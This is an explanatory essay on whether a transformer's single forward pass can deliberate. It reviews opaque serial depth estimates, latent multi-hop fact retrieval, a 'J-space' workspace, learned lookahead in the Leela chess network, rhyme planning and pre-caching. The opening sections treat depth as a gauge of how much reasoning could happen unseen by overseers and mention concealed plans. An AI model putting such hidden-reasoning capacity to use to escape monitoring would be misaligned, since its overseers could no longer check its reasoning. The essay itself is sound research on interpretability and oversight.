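The DeepMind definition leaves people to decide which steps count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule for this in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They want developers to report their models' opaque serial depth so that others can judge how much reasoning might happen unseen.

Under their rule, an output counts as an interpretable step if three conditions hold. The model must have started from training on material that people can understand, including code and images as well as text. It must be able to output only tokens whose meanings came from that training, apart from a few markers with clear meanings. Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its hidden states.

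Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break the rule, even if it makes the reasoning unreadable in practice. That is a considerable concession, but Sheffield and colleagues made it deliberately, so that developers can calculate the depth from a design before they train the model. For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean that each logarithm is rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden state of 1,152 numbers and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more detailed count gives 1,954.

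Depth has grown slowly across open-weight models. It increases roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model that uses sixteen times as many parameters is only about twice as deep. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 sequential steps in one forward pass. If current training trends continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. Developers have obtained most of their extra sequential computation by having models write more text.

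Outsiders can't calculate the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's previous best models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

Sheffield and colleagues also admit that the measure can overstate how much reasoning a model could do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a lot of its depth from repeating a small normalising calculation many times in every layer, but this calculation takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't do any reasoning worth worrying about. Kimi-K3 is deep for its number of layers because it uses a partly recurrent form of attention. They think this depth does matter, though probably less than the same depth from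 ordinary layers would.

Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable because the papers define gates differently. For Gemma 3 1B, the DeepMind bound is 4,490, more than twice Redwood's 1,954, although both papers treat the model's tokens as interpretable. Redwood counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so one gate can multiply two numbers by their weights, add the results and apply ReLU. The small network of depth 9 has only one input number and one output number, so under Redwood's rule a single gate could replace it, and its depth would be 1. Researchers can still use either measure to compare different models if they apply the same rules to all of them.

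### Does limited depth make a pass reactive?

Even if deliberation takes many sequential steps, the limited number that fit in a forward pass does not show that the pass must be reactive. One reason is that the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) say that a transformer may solve small cases of the hard problems easily. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that theorists let the input be arbitrarily long, while real models have a fixed maximum such as 256,000 tokens. Even 256,000 swaps of the five cups would take only 18 rounds of combining. If each round took three layers, a network with 54 layers could do it.

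People can also take only a limited number of sequential steps in a given time. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, so someone who compares two routes for five seconds has time for perhaps one or two thousand firings in a row. We wouldn't say that this person merely reacted. A single pass can't run longer when a choice is difficult, as a person can, so it fails the fifth criterion, but that doesn't mean it fails the others.

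A shallow circuit can also compare a very large number of options. The chess program that always looks four turns ahead has to compare 810,000 lines of play. Once it has scored them, finding the best of 30 moves takes five rounds of pairwise comparison, so working back through all four turns takes only 20 rounds. Looking eight turns ahead would take 40 rounds, but the program would have to compare about 656 billion lines. The number of gates therefore limits this kind of search long before depth does.

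The best argument for a real limit comes from planning under uncertainty. The model-based formula for Q(s, a) applies to a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. To plan for 50 stages, a program can calculate the value of every state at the last stage, use those values to calculate the values at the stage before, and so on back to the start. With 100 states this is only 5,000 values, but the program has to calculate them in 50 successive rounds.

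In the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve planning problems of this kind. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues, writing about concealed plans, think a system can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop one of them and revise it repeatedly.

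Planning avoids this difficulty when every action has a certain outcome, as in finding the shortest route on a map. A network can work out the best routes of up to two steps between all pairs of places, then combine them into routes of up to four steps, then eight. This is the same method as with the cups, and ten rounds are enough for routes of a thousand steps.

The result about uncertain outcomes also concerns problems that keep growing in size, so it doesn't rule out short plans. A network with 62 layers that used one layer for each stage could plan up to 62 stages ahead. Limited depth therefore restricts how far ahead a pass can plan, especially when outcomes are uncertain, but it leaves plenty of layers for comparing options over a few steps.

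### How much of the depth trained networks use

A network may have room for a calculation without learning to do it. *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. Each example shows a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, at ten successive steps. A hidden rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of the two cells on either side. The model has to work out the rule and predict the row one to four steps later. About 4.3 billion rules are possible, and the test used none of those from training, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

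A model with four layers predicted the whole row correctly 95% of the time for one step ahead, 40% for two, and less than 25% for three or four. Adding layers helped much more than making them wider, which fits the theory. But accuracy for three steps stopped improving at about 12 layers, and accuracy for four steps remained poor even with 16. Four layers had been enough to infer the rule and apply it once, so 16 should have been enough to apply it four times, and something besides depth must also have limited these models.

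When Rodkin and colleagues trained the four-layer model to write out each intermediate row, it was right more than 90% of the time at every distance up to four steps. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using each written row to compute the next, rather than from being shown the correct rows during training, because a model trained to predict the same rows in parallel, without reading them back, did hardly any better than before. Rodkin and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not carry over to large language models, which have many more layers and far more varied training.

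## Combining facts in several steps inside one forward pass

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" combines two facts that rarely appear together. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question and 86 the bridge entity, because it links the two facts without appearing in the question or the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "86" and read it back, but one that has to answer immediately must find the age and use it within a single forward pass.

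### The expected route

In the simplest account, attention combines the information that the question is about Tesla and his age at death. An MLP in a fairly low layer then retrieves 86 and adds it to the hidden state. Attention in a higher layer moves 86 to the last position, a higher MLP looks up the element with atomic number 86, and the final layer gives "radon" a high score.

This works only if the network stores the two facts in the right order, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Suppose Tesla's age is in layer 20 and the elements are in layer 10. By the time the network retrieves 86, the pass is already past layer 10, so it can't look up the element there. If a network stored every fact once, in a random layer, the order would be right for half of all two-hop questions and one in six three-hop questions. Real networks may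 store some facts in several places, which would improve these odds.

### Telling a chain from a shortcut

A correct answer doesn't show that the model combined facts in several steps. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Plenty of text mentions both the song and Yoko Ono, so a model could link them directly without retrieving John Lennon. A question can also need fewer steps than its wording suggests. A model may recognise "17th US president" as Andrew Johnson about as easily as it recognises his name, in which case asking for his birthday is practically a one-step question.

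Researchers therefore look for the bridge entity in the hidden states and then change it. If replacing the representation of 86 with that of 79 changes the answer from radon to gold, the network must have been using the number, because the replacement would not affect a memorised link between Tesla and radon.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this kind of swap in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They first built a replacement model that imitates the original with more interpretable components, called features, and traced which features influenced which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

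Because the replacement model only approximates the original, they then tested the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote saying a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

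The tracing also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the model can use both memory and reasoning for a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases to show that these mechanisms exist, not to estimate how common they are. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How long a chain models can manage

Tests of the Tesla type give a better idea of how often models succeed. One set of questions combines unrelated subjects, such as ages at death, atomic numbers, Nobel prizes and the order in which US states joined the union. Each kind of question has many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. When the models had to answer without any written reasoning, their best results were:

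| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models aren't always better. The Gemini figures may be inaccurate because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but it could have missed reasoning that the service didn't report.

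Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 reached these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The filler adds positions but no layers, so it can't let the network do more lookups in sequence. It may help by letting the network attempt the same lookups at many positions in parallel.

Two questions about the mathematician Euler show the difference between parallel and successive lookups. Claude Opus 4.5 was right all 128 times when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. The network can look up both numbers in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5 was wrong all 128 times when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, with atomic number 82, and finding it requires another lookup after the addition.

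However, the number of hops is only part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Matching entries in a table is much easier than recalling facts from training, but these results show that the network has enough layers for at least some four-step chains.

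### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Some failures seem to come from the order of the layers. Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a method called back-patching, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there. In the Tesla example, this would mean copying a state that contains 86 from layer 20 into layer 8, so that layer 10 could use it to look up the element. Models answered more multi-hop questions correctly this way, so they had evidently found the bridge entity before, but in a layer too late to use it.

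Balesni and colleagues looked for other causes by teaching models facts that couldn't have appeared in their original training. They invented 693 sets of three names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these sets, the training included the separate facts and the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. Each question appeared in 30 different wordings, to stop the models from learning a particular phrase.

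Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in written reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, where the researchers could also check probabilities, the correct city was hardly more probable than a random one. Layer order alone can't explain this, since a random order should have allowed about half of the answers to be correct.

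Two attempts by Balesni and colleagues to fix the problem inside Llama also failed. In one, they trained only the lower layers on marriages and only the middle layers on birthplaces, which forced the facts into the right order. In the other, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name in a middle layer.

The same models could combine two new facts if both had appeared in one training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No document in its training could have linked Kevin to Python's creator, so these correct answers are good evidence that the model combined the two facts in two steps.

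Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about made-up entities. They used 95% of these facts to build two-hop training questions and presented the other 5% only on their own. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact (the element, in the Tesla example) had been part of other two-hop questions, even if the first fact (the age) hadn't. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the models could answer a direct question about it, equivalent to "What is element 86?"

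The reason seems to be that the upper layers do different jobs in the two cases. When someone asks directly for element 86, the lower layers retrieve radon by about layer 5, and the layers above only have to convert it into an output. In the Tesla question, the lower layers have only found the number 86 by then, so the upper layers must look up the element themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step of a question in training. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by using a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5. The predictions were nearly perfect for direct questions but much less accurate for two-hop ones.

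This would also explain the results with Russ and Kevin. The test facts about birthplaces had never been the second half of a two-hop question, whereas the identity of Python's creator had probably come up in many contexts. Zhang and colleagues used far smaller models, so their explanation may not hold for GPT-4o. But when they ran the same layers twice, which made the lookup learned for direct questions available again, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions where only the second fact was unfamiliar in this sense.

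### Whether the steps happen in order

If the model takes the expected route, 86 should appear in the hidden states before radon does. Liu and colleagues found that longer chains don't always follow this pattern. They took hidden states from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, inserted them into a prompt asking for a description, and checked which entities the resulting text mentioned. The order was as expected on two-hop questions. But on four-hop questions, Llama's final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which was readable at the subject's name from layer 5.6.

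They propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in higher layers picks out the relevant one. On this account, the words "what element" might weakly activate radon and several other elements before the network has retrieved 86.

Liu and colleagues also corrupted hidden states at different positions to test whether this early recall affects the answer. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few words did more damage than corrupting them at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, it did much less. Early recall therefore seems to matter most in weak models, though both models are small and old by current standards.

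Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a clearer order in newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the hidden state h at one position affects the final layer's hidden state at that position and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

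J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The method also gives each token a direction in the hidden states, which researchers can use to replace one concept with another.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

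Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the "ant" direction already contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In arithmetic, too, intermediate results appeared before the final answer. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later (with depth scaled to 100 layers), and 49 only near the end.

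### A temporary store of unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the hidden states made up of a few of these word directions, and argue that it works like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialised brain processes run separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a small shared store. Criterion 4 requires only the shared store, so it doesn't depend on whether the rest of the comparison with the brain holds.

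The evidence for a store is good. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space could change the capital, language and continent that a model gave, so several lookups can read the same representation. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which suggests that 86 would be harder to swap than Texas. The network may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

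Words can remain in the J-space over many tokens, but its capacity is small. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Words from one category took up less room, perhaps because the model represented the category as a whole. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours quickly displaced the animals. The model also had trouble with a multi-step sum if it had to hold another concept at the same time. Sloman's account predicts such interference when two tasks share a store.

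Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to store in the J-space.

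The J-space therefore separates two kinds of processing within a single pass. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues describe continuing the passage as automatic and answering the question about authors as flexible reasoning. This is a real difference in mechanism, but it concerns whether different processes can use the same information, not whether the network compares options.

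### A chain with one path

Multi-hop retrieval meets part of criterion 3, which requires a mechanism to build new options from reusable parts. The "France" direction is reusable because it works in several kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their small models. By late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer when they replaced its representation of a bridge entity with one from a different fact about the same entity. Models can also combine facts that no document had put together, as with Kevin and Python.

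But the question already lays out the chain of facts. These experiments don't show a network choosing which facts to combine or arranging them into alternative plans. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that their lens shows a collection of concepts but not how they are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the network has represented that the spider has the legs.

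The J-space meets criterion 4 more fully because it holds intermediate results for many different tasks. But it has room for only one or two unrelated words in a layer, so two detailed plans might not easily fit at once.

The Tesla question doesn't require the network to meet criteria 1 and 2. Like the Colosseum's location, Tesla's age at death and the element's atomic number are actual facts, and the network goes from one to the other without computing what would follow if he had died at 79. A clerk who looks up a customer's number in one file and uses it to find an address in another also combines two facts without weighing alternatives. Even if Liu and colleagues are right that several possible answers become active together, those answers compete by strength, which makes the process proto-deliberative at most.

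Reasoning through an intermediate conclusion could reasonably be called deliberation, but that use of the word would also cover a database that follows a reference from one table to another. To match Sloman's example of the car that won't start, a forward pass would need to follow at least two chains, one for each rival explanation, and choose between them. That choice would also have to change when researchers alter the conclusion one chain reaches.

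## Looking ahead and weighing alternatives inside one forward pass

A chess player who gives up a knight to force checkmate two turns later has represented a position that is not yet on the board. Chess is a good place to look for this kind of lookahead in a network because a chess engine can work out the best future moves in advance, so researchers know what to look for in the hidden states. With ordinary text, they have to guess which future words might matter.

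### A chess network without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes one board position and gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without search.

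The network is a transformer with one position per square of the 64-square board instead of one per token. It scores a move using only the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on something it has computed about the rook on h4.

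The first line of evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its hidden states with those from the altered one, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

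Attention heads provide a second line of evidence. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the later move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

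Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the later move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, so the network could not use them to compute what a rook there would attack. In puzzles that continued beyond that move, this kind of intervention reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

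Finally, a probe trained on the network's hidden states predicted the player's next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, so most of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had learned, not from the probe's own computation.

The interventions show that Leela's present choice depends on information about a later move. Leela also represents the rook on h4 without playing the rook move at once, as criterion 1 requires. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so their experiments don't test criterion 2.

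### How far ahead, and how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to longer puzzles. Counting each player's turn as one move, Cruz found that Leela's first move could depend on the squares of the third, fifth and seventh moves. The effect was weaker for later moves. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but still did better than a probe on a random network.

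The results also depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves both land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles with this pattern. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. Some heads also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and others when it didn't. Leela therefore seems to look ahead in different ways for different kinds of positions, whereas a conventional search program uses the same procedure for all of them.

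Within this patchwork, the layer-12 head still seemed to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. That would be surprising if the network had only memorised responses to whole positions.

Cruz then tested whether Leela compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, as expected, because that square directly affects B's score. But patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect. So Leela's choice between two first moves depends partly on what would follow each.

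This is the best evidence from chess for criterion 2, but it doesn't establish that Leela compares outcomes. Patching a square replaces everything the network has stored there, so the experiment may have removed an evaluation of where line B leads, or just a signal that strengthens B's first move. Leela would be comparing outcomes in the first case, but in the second it would be closer to the insect whose fear and hunger suppress each other. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

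### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Looking ahead helps a language model write rhyming couplets, because the second line must end with a particular sound and still make sense. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

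Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the second line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". Tracing the influences on the word "like" in the original line showed that the "rabbit" features had promoted words that introduce a comparison, which is why the construction changed as well as the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the second line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. When the researchers tried the intervention at each position in the carrot couplet, it worked only at the line break.

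They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan.

Claude represents "rabbit" several words before writing it, which is good evidence for criterion 1. But the process spans more than one forward pass. The pass at the line break computes the candidates, and later passes read them from the key-value cache while generating the words that lead up to the chosen one. A plan can therefore continue across many passes without appearing in the text.

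The presence of two candidates also bears on criterion 2. To compare them, a model would need to represent something about how well each would work, such as whether a line about hunger could lead naturally to a rabbit. The experiments show that "habit" takes over when "rabbit" is suppressed, but the weaker of two competing drives would also take over if the stronger one were suppressed. The effect on "like" shows that each candidate is linked to a way of reaching it, but not that the model used those links to decide between the candidates.

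### Planning and improvising

How often researchers find planning depends partly on how they test for it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set two conditions. A feature must encode a word that the model will write later, and suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token leading up to the planned word, and remove that word from the output. They call it improvisation if the feature encodes the word but only has an effect immediately before the model writes it.

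When Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than today's leading ones, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is good, but no features met both conditions. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion ("had to") seem to have combined at the last word to produce "habit". A reader who saw only the two poems could easily think both models had planned.

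The study also tested Gemma on 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. Gemma planned in 13 and improvised in 11, but the other 36 received neither label, so the study gives no reliable overall rate. In some cases the future word was already in the prompt, so a plan couldn't be distinguished from repetition. In others, suppressing a feature made the model produce nonsense.

One of the planned programs calculates tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a pyramid with a triangular base. The correct formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Features for the 2 in "n + 2" were active before Gemma wrote the opening bracket, and suppressing them made it write a different, incorrect program. The base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had features for both the 2 and a minus sign. It wrote an incorrect formula containing the minus sign, but wrote the correct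 one when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. The base model thus represented two incompatible continuations at once. As with "rabbit" and "habit", this looks like competition, since the experiment doesn't show that the model had worked out which formula would be right.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning similarly, as having an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the text before it. In their simplest example, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" first, and in models that plan, features for "accountant" cause that choice. Across Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models planned more. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

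In a third study, *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism in language models with at least a billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added it to the hidden state at the end of a new first line. In most of the 23 open models they tested, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

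This method probably explains part of the disagreement. The added vector may change the network's record of the first line's ending sound, as if the line had ended in "night" instead of "wing". That would also affect a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment, because it would rely on the wrong sound. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the suitably cautious term "planning-compatible" for a hidden state from which a probe can read the coming rhyme much better than from other positions.

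The words before the rhyme are better evidence of looking ahead. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words had been leading towards it to some extent. Small models may therefore represent the rhyme in a general way before reaching it, while choosing a specific word early and building the line around it is rarer and happens more often in large models.

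### Preparing for later tokens

A hidden state can also help with later tokens without containing a plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful at a later position, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the other, breadcrumbs, the network computes something to predict the next token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too.

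They separated the two by changing the training procedure. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the network's parameters as used at position i. The gradients that guide training are then:

ordinary training: Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

myopic training: Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ / ∂θᵢ

In ordinary training, an error at position 50 can change what the network learns to compute at position 10. Myopic training removes this influence. The network can still read earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them to reduce errors at later positions.

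Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task that required pre-caching. Each position contained a random number x. The network usually had to repeat it, but at some positions it had to add up sin(10x) for the ten numbers before it. A two-layer network has little room to compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute and store each one as its number arrives. The ordinary network learned to do this even when only 1% of positions needed the sum. Its error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum was needed. The myopic network's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

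The difference was much smaller for natural language. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what small models pass forward. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

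These figures don't measure how often a model looks ahead in the sense of criterion 1. Pre-caching can happen without lookahead, as when a model stores a sine for a later sum without representing any possible future. Lookahead can also be a breadcrumb. For example, a model has to represent "accountant" to choose "an" as the next token, so even myopic training would encourage that representation.

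The task also affects how much information the hidden states contain about distant tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured this information for each later token. On text generated from a formal grammar, most of it concerned the next few tokens. When the model had to find a path, the hidden states contained much more information about distant ones. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two 7-billion-parameter models that had learned to rearrange piles of coloured blocks. The probes could predict a few upcoming moves, but less accurately for later ones. Researchers have also found representations of future moves in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, including some recurrent networks. Such measurements alone don't show that a network uses the information.

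### Tempting answers in the early layers

If a network's leading answer changes during a single pass, that may also be a sign of deliberation. Psychologists have a standard set of questions that people often answer quickly and wrongly. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

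*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* examined language models on questions of this type with the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion into token scores to the hidden states of earlier layers. The intuitive answer tended to lead in the early layers, even when the model's behaviour was consistent with the correct answer. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Hu (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 20 open models in six domains and found a similar pattern. The models seemed to favour the wrong answer at first on tasks where people would be expected to feel torn between answers. Changes across the layers also helped predict measurements of how people process the same tasks, beyond what the final output predicted. Larger models were not always more human-like.

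Two circuits that finish at different depths could produce the same readings without the network ever evaluating its first answer and correcting it. A simple association could promote "10 cents" by layer 10, and a longer calculation could add a stronger signal for "5 cents" by layer 30. The logit lens may also be inaccurate at early layers, which may encode information differently from the last one.

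For this process to count as comparison, the network would have to use information about why the tempting answer is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Researchers could look for a representation of that total and change it to the correct total, $1.10. If the network then stopped rejecting the tempting answer, it would evidently have been checking that answer against the question. Until someone finds such a check, the change across layers is best treated as competition, which Sloman calls proto-deliberative.

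### Has training compressed the search?

All the apparent lookahead could come from past search. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to imitate the results of tree searches run by an earlier version. On this view, Leela resembles the lookup table of chess moves, except that it has compressed millions of search results into patterns it can recognise. Jenner and colleagues mention another chess network, by Ruoss and colleagues (2024), with a similar design that plays about as strongly without search.

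The objection can also account for much of the detailed evidence. The rook's access to h4 and the king's lack of escape are both features of the present board. The network may have learned that this pattern makes a knight sacrifice on g6 a good move. Its rook heads would then help it recognise the pattern, and blocking them would make its choice of move worse even if it never represented a sequence of moves. Cruz's finding that the network relies on different heads for different kinds of puzzle fits this explanation well.

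Neither playing strength nor the history of the training data can settle whether a network is deliberating. A strong network without an external search program may have learned to search internally. A network could also compress the results of a very large search by learning to carry out a smaller one, which would still be deliberation. Leela reuses the same head for moves at different distances, which suggests that it has learned something more general than a long list of positions, although pattern recognition can be general too.

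Cruz found lines A and B represented together, and Lindsey and colleagues found the same for "rabbit" and "habit". To show that a model compares such options, researchers would also need to change its evaluation of one option while leaving the option itself intact. In chess, they could replace a representation of "this line ends in checkmate" with "this line loses the rook". If Leela then switched to a second line, and switched back when the researchers made the second line even worse, its choice would depend on a comparison of outcomes. None of the chess or rhyme experiments has isolated an evaluation in this way.

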